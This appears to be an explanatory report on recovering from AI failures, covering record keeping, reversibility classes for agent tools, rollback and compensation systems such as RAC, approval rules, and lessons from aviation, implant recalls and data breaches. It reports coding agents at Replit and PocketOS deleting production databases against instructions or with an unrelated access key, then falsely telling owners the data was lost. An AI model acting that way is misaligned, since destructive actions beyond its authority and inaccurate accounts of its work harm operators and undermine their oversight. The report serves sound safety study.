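| A random sample of conversations without names | Roughly | No |
| Account, version and time only | Only by testing a saved copy of the faulty version | It can find everyone who used that version, but not who received a bad answer |
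| Nothing | Only by testing a saved copy | No, so it has to rely on a public notice |

Keeping only the account, model version and time reveals little about what users discussed, and it works well for a specialised service. A company whose tax assistant gave wrong answers for a week could write to a few thousand customers and ask them to check their returns. With only these records, OpenAI would have had to write to a large part of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, and most would have received a warning that didn't concern them. The provider could make such a warning more useful by showing the model's version beside each saved answer and offering to recheck any conversation a user chooses to submit.

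A provider can also keep full conversations for a short period, then only the model version and timestamp. This would have been enough for the April update, which OpenAI recognised as faulty within three days of starting the rollout. It would have failed in Michigan, where the agency ran MiDAS for almost two years before switching off its automatic decisions. The right period therefore depends on how long a fault is likely to go unnoticed and how much harm it can do in the meantime. The case for keeping records for years is strong for decisions about benefits, credit or medical treatment, since the people concerned may need them to appeal, and much weaker for casual conversation.

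Any scheme that deletes data automatically needs a way to suspend deletion when someone suspects a fault. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and takes 40 days to agree that something is wrong, it will have lost the first ten days of evidence.

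## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone?

A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only when somebody follows it, whereas an agent can do harm directly. In two well-documented cases, a coding agent deleted a company's live database, and the owner first believed the data was gone but later recovered it.

### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Nine days into the work, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held the live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters.

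The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that every version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on 19 July, in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr blames the false answer partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation.

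Accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while heise online's *Artificial intelligence* mentions a backup that he could import. The heise article also reports that the records were real but the app was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

The second case did more damage. PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to its founder, Crane (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which is kept separate for testing. When a login failed to match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.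 It used an access key from an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletions. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails as their customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

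Railway did have a copy. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane. Railway engineer Abdelwahab (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) later explained that the company keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" on the customer's screen. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back but doesn't say which copy Railway used.

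Another Railway customer suffered much the same loss as PocketOS but could not rely on the host's copy. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had wiped a database's contents with a command run inside the database, and asked for the same rescue. The reply on Railway's forum was that the company could reverse the deletion of a volume, but not a command that a customer's database had carried out as instructed. Railway could not help unless the customer had made backups.

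An operator can check in advance whether an agent's deletions can be undone by deleting a disposable database and trying to restore it. The drill should use the same route and access rights as the agent. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, so a drill there would have succeeded, but the agent used the API, which at the time deleted volumes immediately.

An agent's statements about whether data can be recovered are weak evidence, because the agent may not have access to the backups or know how they work. Replit's agent described recoverable data as lost. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and called deleting a database volume the "most destructive, irreversible action possible". It was wrong on both points. A false report of permanent loss can cause further harm if the owner stops looking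 for a copy or overwrites one. SaaStr says this nearly happened to Lemkin.

### The agent's state and the state of the world

Reverting an agent can mean installing an earlier model, cutting its conversation back to an earlier point, or removing something from its memory. None of these would have restored the PocketOS database. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's epistemic state, which is its context and accumulated information, from the world state, which is whatever its actions have changed outside it. The paper argues that software can always restore the epistemic state by cutting the context short, but can only partly restore the world state.

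Even the agent's own state can be hard to restore if the agent keeps a long-term memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one task to the next, points out that deleting a record often leaves behind summaries and other copies made from it. An agent that stored a wrong bank account number might still find it in a summary after the original record is deleted.

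The survey separates three kinds of rollback. Internal-state rollback takes back a stored fact, or a decision about how to combine stored facts. Workflow rollback compensates for the completed steps of a task that has failed partway. External-effect rollback undoes something the agent has done in the world, such as a payment or a deletion. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed offer any of the three, and Ding and colleagues think the number that can reverse external effects is almost certainly smaller. They found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it used. The survey covers a selection of works from a fast-growing field, so the count is a rough guide.

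Restoring an agent to an earlier state without reversing its external actions can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays a bill, and the operator then restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The bill is still in the agent's inbox, and nothing in its context shows that it has paid. It may pay again, as in the cash-machine example of the output commit problem. Ding and colleagues describe research that addresses this by recording external effects and, after a restore, supplying the recorded result instead of sending the request again. The record has to survive the rollback, so an operator shouldn't keep it only in the agent's memory.

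### Reversibility classes

An agent can have permission to use a tool without knowing whether anyone can reverse the result. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes labeling every tool with one of five reversibility classes. The classes describe what happens when a call succeeds as requested.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | A tool with this draft label |
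|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act freely | Read rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Save a version of a project in Git, a version-control program |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Create a database table |
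| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Clear the list of changes waiting to be saved in Git |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without a person's authorisation | Write to a database |

Exact restoration (R1) is possible only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible already has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

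The PocketOS incident shows why all three matter. Railway had the record, so the data was recoverable, but Crane had no authority to restore it. The restore took half an hour, but it took about two days to get it started. By then, customers had turned up at rental desks on Saturday morning and found that staff had no record of their bookings, and restoring the database could not undo that disruption.

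Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They rated 333 as R0 and 115 as R4, so 57% of the 203 tools that change anything are R4. Most changes agents make could still be reversible, because each label covers the broadest effect a tool can have, and agents may use some tools far more than others. For example, the tool for writing to a database can permanently delete data, but it can also change one value that somebody has saved beforehand and can restore. Waghmare and Sufi therefore use narrower rules to lower the class of particular requests, and treat any unrecognised request as R4.

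The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry had placed in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. Sufi kept just one of the 31 R1 labels. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might have noticed a change and who could carry out the recovery, which depend on where a tool is used as well as on the tool. Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had suggested, so the review doesn't measure accuracy. It does suggest that an operator shouldn't take a label of "restorable" on trust.

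### Restoring a snapshot can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi used small text files to test whether a saved copy makes it easy to undo an agent's edit. In each test, a program made the agent's edit, and sometimes a second edit from someone else followed. They then tried to undo the first edit with one of three methods.

If nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, all three methods undid the edit. If somebody had changed a different paragraph, restoring the whole saved copy removed that later work along with the agent's edit, in all four files. The second method restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, so in this case it did nothing and left the decision to a person. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from later ones. It removed the agent's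 edit and kept the later change. When both edits were on the same line, it also left the file alone.

Databases and version histories have the same problem. An agent created a table, and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state but destroyed the new row. In Git, the standard undo steps back by one saved version, so when a colleague had saved a version after the agent, it removed the colleague's version from the history and kept the agent's.

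In the database test, the restored system would pass a check that compares it with its earlier state, even though somebody had lost data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking separately that the mistake is gone and that legitimate later work is still there. They made the edits one after another in their tests, so the results don't show what happens if somebody is typing during the recovery.

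PocketOS probably faced this difficulty on a larger scale. By the time Railway recovered the original database, rental firms had been working for a day or more from the three-month-old copy and adding bookings by hand. Replacing that copy with the original would have restored three months of records but removed the weekend's entries, unless somebody merged the two. Railway's account doesn't describe how PocketOS handled this.

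### Compensating for an agent's actions

If an agent can't restore the earlier state, it may still be able to compensate. SagaLLM, a system for agents, borrows the saga from database design. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM as having a language model plan the whole task in advance and a person approve the plan. The model then turns the plan into a program with a compensating step for each action.

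Perera and colleagues object that a plan can't cover failures nobody foresaw, and that SagaLLM may have to plan again after each surprise. Their own system, RAC, keeps a log of what the agent has done and uses it to work out what to reverse. One of their test tasks asks an agent to book flights for three people and leave no bookings behind if it can't complete all three. The test is rigged so that the third booking fails. RAC is designed to handle it as follows:

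1. Before each booking, RAC writes the tool's name and inputs to the log and marks the entry as pending. After a success, it adds the result, including the confirmation number, and marks the entry as completed.
2. When the third booking fails, RAC tries again if the error looks temporary. If that doesn't work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If there is none, RAC reads the log, works out which actions depended on which, and puts them in reverse order.
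4. For each booking, it finds the matching cancellation tool and takes the confirmation number from the log. It cancels the second person's flight and then the first's.
5. It adds a summary to the agent's context, so that the agent doesn't go on to charge for flights that no longer exist.

RAC needs each action paired with a compensating action that reverses it, such as cancelling a flight after booking one. The agent's developer or the tool's maker can specify these pairs. Otherwise a language model guesses them, as it did in most of the tests. If a compensating action fails, RAC reports the error to the user. In the published pseudocode, the rollback then ends, even if earlier actions have not yet been undone.

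The weakest part of the design is that RAC treats any tool with no known compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification and defend it with the example of a print command, which has no "unprint" counterpart. They argue that if RAC raised an error whenever it failed to find a compensation, it would interrupt a lot of harmless work. They add that no compensation system can do anything about an action that has no compensation.

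That defence justifies letting RAC run the print command, but not treating the command as harmless. Sending a confidential file to a stranger has no compensating action either, but someone who knew about it could at least warn those affected. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat unknown requests as irreversible, which is safer but causes more interruptions. RAC could avoid both problems by letting such actions run and listing them as "not reversed" after a rollback. Perera and colleagues leave alternatives to future work, including letting the user decide or asking a language model whether an action has side effects.

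In tests on simulated customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, about the same as SagaLLM (97%, 98% and 100%). An ordinary agent without either system succeeded in 82%, 90% and 45%. Handing the customer to a human could also count as a success if the agent left nothing half done.

The differences were larger for failures that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Perera and colleagues ran three such tasks three times each. RAC succeeded in eight of the nine runs, SagaLLM in four and the ordinary agent in none. With its usual limits removed, SagaLLM once carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. RAC's one failure was on the flight-booking task, where it averaged 15 compensations instead of the required two. When the researchers repeated that task with a more advanced model, GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three times.

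Nine runs is a small sample, and the comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM. SagaLLM's published code didn't work for Perera and colleagues, who repaired it themselves after getting no reply from its developers.

The tests also leave out the hardest cases. Every system had a set of compensating tools, and success meant leaving the simulated records clean. Nobody read a message or acted on a booking before it was undone. Each problem also began with an error that RAC could detect, such as a rejected payment or a broken machine. The PocketOS deletion returned no error, because Railway's system did what the agent had asked. Developers can add checks for such mistakes to RAC, but the tests didn't measure how well those checks work.

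### One mistake, four actions

Suppose a small furniture shop has an AI agent that handles its suppliers' letters. A supplier sends a quote for 100 chairs at £60 each, and the agent mistakes it for an invoice for chairs already delivered. It adds a delivery to the shared purchasing file, changes the stock figure in the database from 0 to 100, pays the £6,000 and e-mails 2,000 customers to say the chairs are available. The manager notices the mistake the next morning. By then a colleague has added notes to the file, and customers have ordered 12 chairs, reducing the stock figure to 88.

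| Action | Best available remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the file | Merge the saved copy with the current one, so that the delivery disappears and the colleague's notes stay | Anything staff did because they believed the delivery was real |
| Change the database row | Restore the old figure if nobody has changed it since; otherwise a person corrects it | 12 orders for chairs the shop doesn't have |
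| Pay the invoice | Stop the payment if the bank still can; otherwise ask the supplier for a refund or credit | Possible fees, days without the money, and a record of both payments |
| E-mail the customers | Send a correction to the same 2,000 people, and write personally to the 12 who ordered | People who miss the correction, or who have already turned down another seller |

The database row shows why a conditional undo is useful. An instruction to "set the figure to 0 if it is still 100" would change nothing, because the figure is now 88, and the failed undo would alert the manager to the orders. An unconditional reset would correct the stock figure but hide the fact that the shop owes 12 people a chair.

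The manager depends on the bank or the supplier to reverse the payment. If the shop can sell 100 chairs, the cheapest repair may be a forward fix. The manager could accept the quote, treat the £6,000 as an advance payment, and tell the 12 customers that their chairs will be late.

The published schemes would differ on whether the payment or the e-mail is harder to undo. Zhai and colleagues count a settled payment as irreversible but an e-mail as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in R4, because nobody can make the recipients forget it. A payment that the supplier is willing to return seems to fit R3. An operator who uses such labels to decide when an agent must ask for approval should therefore check how the scheme defines "irreversible".

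RAC probably would not have reacted by itself, because all four actions succeeded. If a later error had set off a rollback, RAC would have begun with the e-mail, the last action. If it had no compensating action for sending an e-mail, it would have treated the message as harmless and sent the customers no correction. Undoing actions in reverse order can also miss deadlines. If the bank can stop the payment only until ten o'clock, the manager should ring the bank first.

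### Asking first

The shop could have avoided the worst of this if the agent had needed permission to pay and to send the e-mail. Requests for permission take people's time, and Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many there would be by counting the points at which different rules would have paused the agent. They used 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly in simulated customer service. Nobody was attacking the agent in 1,209 of the runs. The others contained planted instructions meant to make it do something harmful, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of those.

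| When the agent has to ask | Requests in the 1,209 benign runs | Successful benign runs with no request (of 770) | Harmful actions that would have needed approval (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 312 | 9 |
| Before any write | 1,895 | 118 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, taking account of what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 119 | 29 |

Asking by reversibility class produces about 1.6 requests per benign run, or roughly one for every five actions, and would have interrupted 651 of the 770 successful runs at least once. Waghmare and Sufi had expected their classes to require fewer requests than asking before every write, and acknowledge that they didn't. The classes did catch 11 more harmful actions, but all 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. Without that assumption, the number of harmful actions caught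 was again 18.

Limiting requests to high-severity actions would have cut the number of requests by more than 40%, but it would also have let through 20 of the 29 harmful actions. Saving a copy before the agent changes a file can make some requests unnecessary, but this removed only one request in the benign runs because the agents in these recordings rarely made private file changes that a saved copy can fully reverse.

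If a person spent 30 seconds on each request, the requests from 1,209 runs would take about 16 hours, or less than a minute per run. Waiting for answers may cause more delay than reading the requests, since an agent that works overnight might stop at its first request and wait until morning. People who get frequent requests may also start approving them without looking. The replay can't measure either effect, because no person answered the requests.

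Approval also helps only if the person can tell what the action would affect. The command that deleted the PocketOS database identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. A person who thought the volume belonged to staging, as the agent had assumed, judging by its explanation, might well have approved the command. A useful request would have said that the volume held the production database and that the API would delete it immediately. Crane wants people to have to type the volume's name to confirm a deletion. He also argues that the hosting company's systems must enforce this check, since his agent already had written instructions not to run destructive commands. Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters had also failed to stop his agent.

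Some delays protect people without asking them to approve anything. Railway now also applies its 48-hour hold to deletions made through the API, so a customer can reverse a mistake in that time. A shop could likewise hold an agent's mass e-mails and payments until the next morning, which would have let the furniture shop's manager cancel both. Delay has the same limits here as on Brown and Patterson's mail server, and it can also retain private data that a customer wants deleted immediately. But it changes what an agent's mistake can do, which Zhai and colleagues consider the only way to reduce these losses, since better planning can't reverse an action already taken. The operator can then reserve approval requests for actions that nobody can delay or reverse, so reviewers have fewer to read.

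## How do fields that cannot restore the past investigate failures?

Air accident investigators, makers of medical implants and computer-security teams have long dealt with failures that nobody can reverse. An airline cannot bring back a crashed plane, removing a faulty implant puts the patient at risk again, and a company cannot retrieve data that a thief has copied. Like web engineers, people in these fields often act before they know the cause, but they cannot go back to an earlier version. Their response depends on whom they can reach and how much harm the remedy might cause.

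### Air accidents

Countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. According to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a guide from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, these investigations aim only to help prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries of the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer can each appoint a representative, so people who know the aircraft take part.

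IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, sets out the main duties in an accident investigation. The investigating body must be independent of the national aviation authority. The country where the accident happened must protect the evidence and keep the aircraft and its contents in safe custody for as long as investigators need them. Within 30 days, investigators should produce a preliminary report, which gives the established facts and the progress so far but need not name a cause. They should publish it if the accident has drawn heightened public attention.

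The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. Before publishing it, investigators send a draft to the other countries taking part, which have 30 days to comment and can ask for 60. If investigators reject a comment, they attach it to the report. If the investigation runs past 12 months, they have to release an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

Annex 13 requires investigators to recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of their work, without waiting for any of these reports. They can only recommend it, and a regulator, manufacturer or airline has to carry it out.

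### The grounding of the MD-11

On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11F, a three-engine cargo plane, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing came off together. The plane crashed into buildings beyond the runway, killing the three crew and eleven people on the ground. Another person died of their injuries 51 days later.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent investigators to the airport the next day. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2025), they started with the site and with "perishable data", evidence that would soon disappear. They recovered the cockpit voice recorder, which held about two hours of sound, and the flight data recorder, which held about 63 hours of measurements from 24 flights. They moved the parts they found near the runway to a secure hangar and kept the broken engine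 mount for laboratory examination. They also kept the matching mount from the right wing.

While this work was going on, UPS followed Boeing's recommendation and grounded its MD-11s on 7 November. On 8 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, banned all MD-11 flights until operators had inspected and corrected each plane using a method the FAA approved. On 14 November it extended the ban to the older DC-10 and MD-10, bringing the total to 167 US-registered aircraft.

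In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the FAA acknowledged that the cause was still under investigation and called the ban an interim action. It included the older models because their engines were attached in a similar way. The NTSB also noted in its preliminary report that a DC-10 had lost its left engine and pylon during take-off from Chicago in 1979, in a crash that killed 273 people.

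The preliminary report described fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated loads, in the lugs that held the pylon to the wing. In January 2026, the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* added that the metal ring of a bearing inside those lugs had cracked around its whole circumference. In February 2011, Boeing had told operators about four such failures on three other planes and had concluded that they would not endanger a flight. Boeing recommended replacing worn bearings with a redesigned version, but still allowed operators to fit the old design.

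*UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at hearings in May 2026 that they had misunderstood the risk. UPS had never required the detailed bearing inspections that Boeing recommended, and blamed Boeing's reassuring assessment. The plane was not overdue for its scheduled checks. UPS had last inspected the mount closely in October 2021, on a six-year cycle. The plane had made 21,043 flights, and a special inspection of the lugs was not due until 29,200.

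Aviation responded to the crash within days, but its response to the earlier warnings had been weak for more than 14 years. A mistaken official finding that a known defect is harmless can do lasting damage, because people who rely on it stop investigating the defect.

On 11 May 2026 the FAA said it had approved a procedure for returning the MD-11 to service, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. FedEx had completed the required work and flown at least two of its MD-11s the weekend before. AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* reports that the grounding could cost FedEx up to $175 million. UPS had already retired its MD-11 fleet. In July, the NTSB's final report was still months away. The FAA grounded the planes because of a plausible shared danger and released them once it had a repair it trusted, so neither decision had to wait for the full explanation.

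### The withdrawal of Sprint Fidelis

An airline can stop flying a faulty plane, but a patient with a faulty heart implant still needs the implant to work. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and gives an electric shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. A thin wire called a lead connects it to the heart. If the lead breaks, the device may mistake electrical noise for a dangerous rhythm and give an unnecessary shock, or it may fail to give a shock the patient needs.

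Medtronic began selling the Sprint Fidelis lead in March 2005, according to NEJM Clinician's *ICD Lead Recall Frightens Patients, Physicians Alike* (2007), and its small diameter made it the company's best-selling defibrillator lead. In March 2007 the company told doctors about fractures in the lead and how best to implant it. On 15 October, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the leads, it stopped distribution worldwide and asked for all unused ones back.

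Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), a letter to doctors, reported 665 confirmed fractures among returned leads. The returns suggested that 99.2% of leads were still working after 30 months, but Medtronic warned that this figure was too high because many failed leads never came back. A study that followed patients and remote monitoring of about 25,000 leads both put the 30-month figure at 97.7%, counting failures from any cause. Medtronic also knew of five deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor.

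The comparable figure for an older Medtronic lead, Sprint Quattro, was 99.1%. The difference was not yet statistically significant, though Medtronic expected it to become so if the failures continued at the same rate. The company stopped selling the newer lead anyway. Doctors could implant another lead instead, so a mistaken withdrawal would have done new patients relatively little harm.

Patients who already had the lead could have it removed, but removal carried its own risks. In published studies, between 1.4% and 7.3% of lead removals had caused death or a complication that needed surgery. At those rates, removing all 268,000 leads would have caused roughly 3,800 to 19,600 major complications. By comparison, a 2.3% failure rate would mean about 6,200 failed leads at 30 months, and doctors could hope to catch some of those before they did harm. Medtronic and its panel of independent doctors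 therefore advised against removing working leads except in unusual cases.

That calculation was rough. The removal studies covered problematic or infected leads, including pacemaker leads from the mid-1990s, so the risks of removing a fairly new defibrillator lead may have been different. The failure figure covered only 30 months, and patients could expect to keep the lead much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledged, in a statement reproduced in the recall file of Medtronic (2008), that it did not know whether the rate would rise. *Recalled ICD Leads* (DiMarco) summarises a later Canadian study in which 80 of 6,181 leads (1.29%) had failed after an average of 21 months, but that study could not settle the longer-term risk either.

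Doctors could not safely remove the lead, but they could still reduce the danger with forward fixes that worked around it. Medtronic told them to reprogram the defibrillator to wait for more fast heartbeats before giving a shock, which made an unnecessary shock less likely. It also told them to switch on an alert for unusual electrical resistance, an early sign of a break. If a lead did break, the doctor could cap it, leave it in place and implant a new one beside it.

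The word "recall" itself could have caused harm. The FDA classified the withdrawal as a recall but worried that patients would think a surgeon had to remove the lead and return it. It explained in its statement that the word did not mean this, and its consumer advice was that patients should not seek routine removal.

### Checking that a warning has arrived

Medtronic could warn patients because it had records of many of them. US rules let the FDA require makers of certain implants to track each device after it leaves the factory and record which patient receives it. Medtronic packed a registration form with every lead and used the completed forms to build a database of patients and their doctors.

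On 13 October 2007 the company sent its letter, dated 15 October, by next-day delivery to doctors who had implanted the leads or were looking after the patients. On 17 October it wrote to hospitals that had received leads but not registered them as implanted. Letters to patients were due on 22 October, which gave their doctors a week to prepare for questions. Staff also marked the affected models in the company's distribution system so that nobody could ship them by mistake.

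The records were incomplete. Medtronic later found more doctors through new registration forms, replies to its letter and database updates. It wrote to them on 14 February 2008, four months after the others, and enclosed a note explaining the delay.

Companies follow up recall letters with effectiveness checks, which under US recall rules should establish whether recipients got the notice and took the right action. The FDA can ask a company to check every recipient, a sample or none, depending on the recall. Medtronic told its sales representatives to visit each doctor and hospital in their area to confirm receipt and answer questions. Every hospital had confirmed receipt by the end of September 2008, but the company's report to the FDA a month later, more than a year after the withdrawal, still listed doctors who had not.

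The report also counted the leads that hospitals had returned, which is good evidence that the hospitals acted. For doctors, it mentioned only whether they had received the letter, and a doctor could confirm receipt without ever switching on the alert. Finding out how well the advice was protecting patients would have required checking the defibrillators' settings, which is harder than counting replies.

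### Stolen data

Medtronic could at least get its unused leads back. After a data breach, a company usually still has its data, but someone else has a copy too. Even if the thief returns or deletes that copy, the company cannot reliably tell whether others exist.

In April 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), its current guidance on computer-security incidents. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations* explains that this was the first update since 2012 and that it organises the work under the six functions of NIST's wider security framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Responding includes containing the incident, estimating its size, preserving evidence and notifying those concerned.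 Recovering means restoring systems and operations, which doesn't make stolen data secret again.

Responders therefore try to make the data less useful. They can cancel a stolen password or access key within minutes, and a bank can replace a card number within days. Other data is much harder to change. The US government rarely replaces a Social Security number, which identifies a person for life, and nobody can change a date of birth.

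The 2017 breach at Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records, involved all of these problems. Attackers entered in May through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software component for websites. A fix had been available since March, but Equifax had not applied it to the affected system. Its staff noticed suspicious traffic on 29 July and took the system offline the next day. That stopped the theft, but the attackers still had the records they had copied. Equifax hired an outside security firm to find out what they had taken.

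Equifax announced the breach on 7 September, 40 days after noticing the traffic. It estimated that the attackers had reached the personal details of 143 million Americans, including names, Social Security numbers and birth dates, and about 209,000 payment-card numbers. The count was still incomplete, and Equifax added 2.5 million people in October and another 2.4 million the following March.

Equifax offered free credit monitoring and a website where people could check whether they were affected. People could also freeze their credit records, which stops most lenders from seeing them and so makes it difficult for a thief to borrow in the victim's name. The stolen number is still accurate after a freeze, but it is less useful to a thief. To know they needed a freeze, people had to hear about the breach and trust the message. Equifax made this harder when its Twitter account sent customers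 to a lookalike website, which a software developer had built to show how easily a criminal could imitate the real one.

### Speed, certainty and when to stop

The fields differ in where they begin and in what has to happen before the work is over.

| | Air accidents | Implanted devices | Data breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steps | Secure the wreckage and recorders; ground similar aircraft if they may share the danger | Stop new implants and advise doctors on existing ones | Shut the attacker out and establish what they copied |
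| Who investigates | An independent public body, with help from the companies involved | Mainly the manufacturer, which reports to a regulator | Mainly the breached company and firms it hires |
| Who gets the warning | Owners and operators of the aircraft | Doctors and hospitals, then patients | The people in the stolen records, and often regulators |
| When the work ends | Flights resume after an approved repair; the investigation ends with a final report | Monitoring lasts as long as patients rely on the device | Systems may be back within days, but people stay at risk while the data is useful |

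These fields differ most in how much they establish before warning people. The FAA banned flights four days after the Louisville crash, when it knew little more than that an engine had come off. Equifax investigated for almost six weeks before it told the public. The company had some reason to wait, because a breach notice is more useful if it reaches the right people and tells them what the thief has. But criminals could have used the records during those weeks, when people did not know to freeze their credit. Equifax could have given a general warning first and the details later, much as the NTSB publishes facts before it determines a cause.

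Medtronic stopped new implants before the statistics were conclusive, but it would have needed much stronger evidence to recommend removing leads that worked. The difference is mostly due to the consequences of a false alarm. Grounding aircraft unnecessarily costs airlines money, while an unnecessary operation can kill a patient. The same evidence can justify one remedy and not another, so a team that asks only whether it is certain enough to act may be asking too general a question.

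Whom to tell depends partly on who can do something about the danger. Passengers cannot inspect an engine mount, so the FAA wrote to owners and operators. Heart patients needed their doctors to change the settings. Victims of a breach often have to protect themselves, so a letter to their bank or employer would not be enough.

Aviation also separates learning from blame more strictly than the other two. An independent investigator has less to lose from an embarrassing finding than a company investigating its own product. But people find it hard to keep learning and blame separate. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told Funk that the board now had to "apportion that responsibility" among Boeing, UPS, the FAA and a maintenance firm.

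### How far the comparison with AI holds

A grounding order works because regulators can find the planes. Each has a serial number and a registered owner, and the FAA sent its order to all known US owners and operators. Anyone can also see whether a plane is flying. Transport Topics confirmed FedEx's first flights from a public flight-tracking site. If somebody runs a downloaded model on a home computer, neither the developer nor a regulator will normally see it. A file's hash doesn't solve this. Every exact copy has the same hash, so, like a product's model number, it cannot show how many copies exist or who has them.

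Aircraft and implants don't multiply during an investigation. Medtronic nearly capped the number of patients at risk when it stopped distribution and recovered its stock. Runway could not cap the number of copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by removing it, since anyone with the file could upload it again. A published model has to be contained very early, and even then containment may fail.

Medtronic knew roughly how many leads doctors had implanted, so it could estimate how often they failed. The developer of an open-weight model has only a download count, which is a poor measure of use, and hears about only some of the failures. Returned leads made Medtronic's product look more reliable than it was, and most users of a faulty model have nothing to return. A developer could get a better estimate by having a group of companies agree to report their use and problems, as patients did in Medtronic's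 follow-up study, though those companies might not resemble the model's other users.

The biggest difference between these fields and AI is that some people want an AI model's flaw. Airlines and patients don't want engines or leads to fail, so a clear warning gives almost everyone a reason to cooperate, but an offender who uses an image generator to make abuse material wants it to keep working that way. A data breach is a closer comparison, because thieves also benefit from keeping their copies. Responders have to reduce the harm those copies can do, for instance by fixing software that a dangerous model could attack. This isn't always possible, because although a company can change a password after a breach, no equivalent change would stop an image generator from making abuse pictures.

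Honest users of a flawed model, such as a hospital that needs it for unaffected tasks, are more like doctors with patients to look after, because a hurried replacement could introduce new errors. If they followed Medtronic's approach, they would keep the model, add checks around the faulty part and replace the model when the balance of risks changed. They would need to estimate the risks of both keeping and replacing it. Medtronic had published complication rates for removing a lead, but few organisations have measured how often replacing a model causes harm.

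These older methods suit agents and hosted models better than published weights. An operator can revoke an agent's access keys, as security teams do after a breach, though this doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. If a hosted provider has kept its account records, they can serve the same purpose as Medtronic's registration forms. The provider can also use the effectiveness check to find out whether users read a correction and acted on it.

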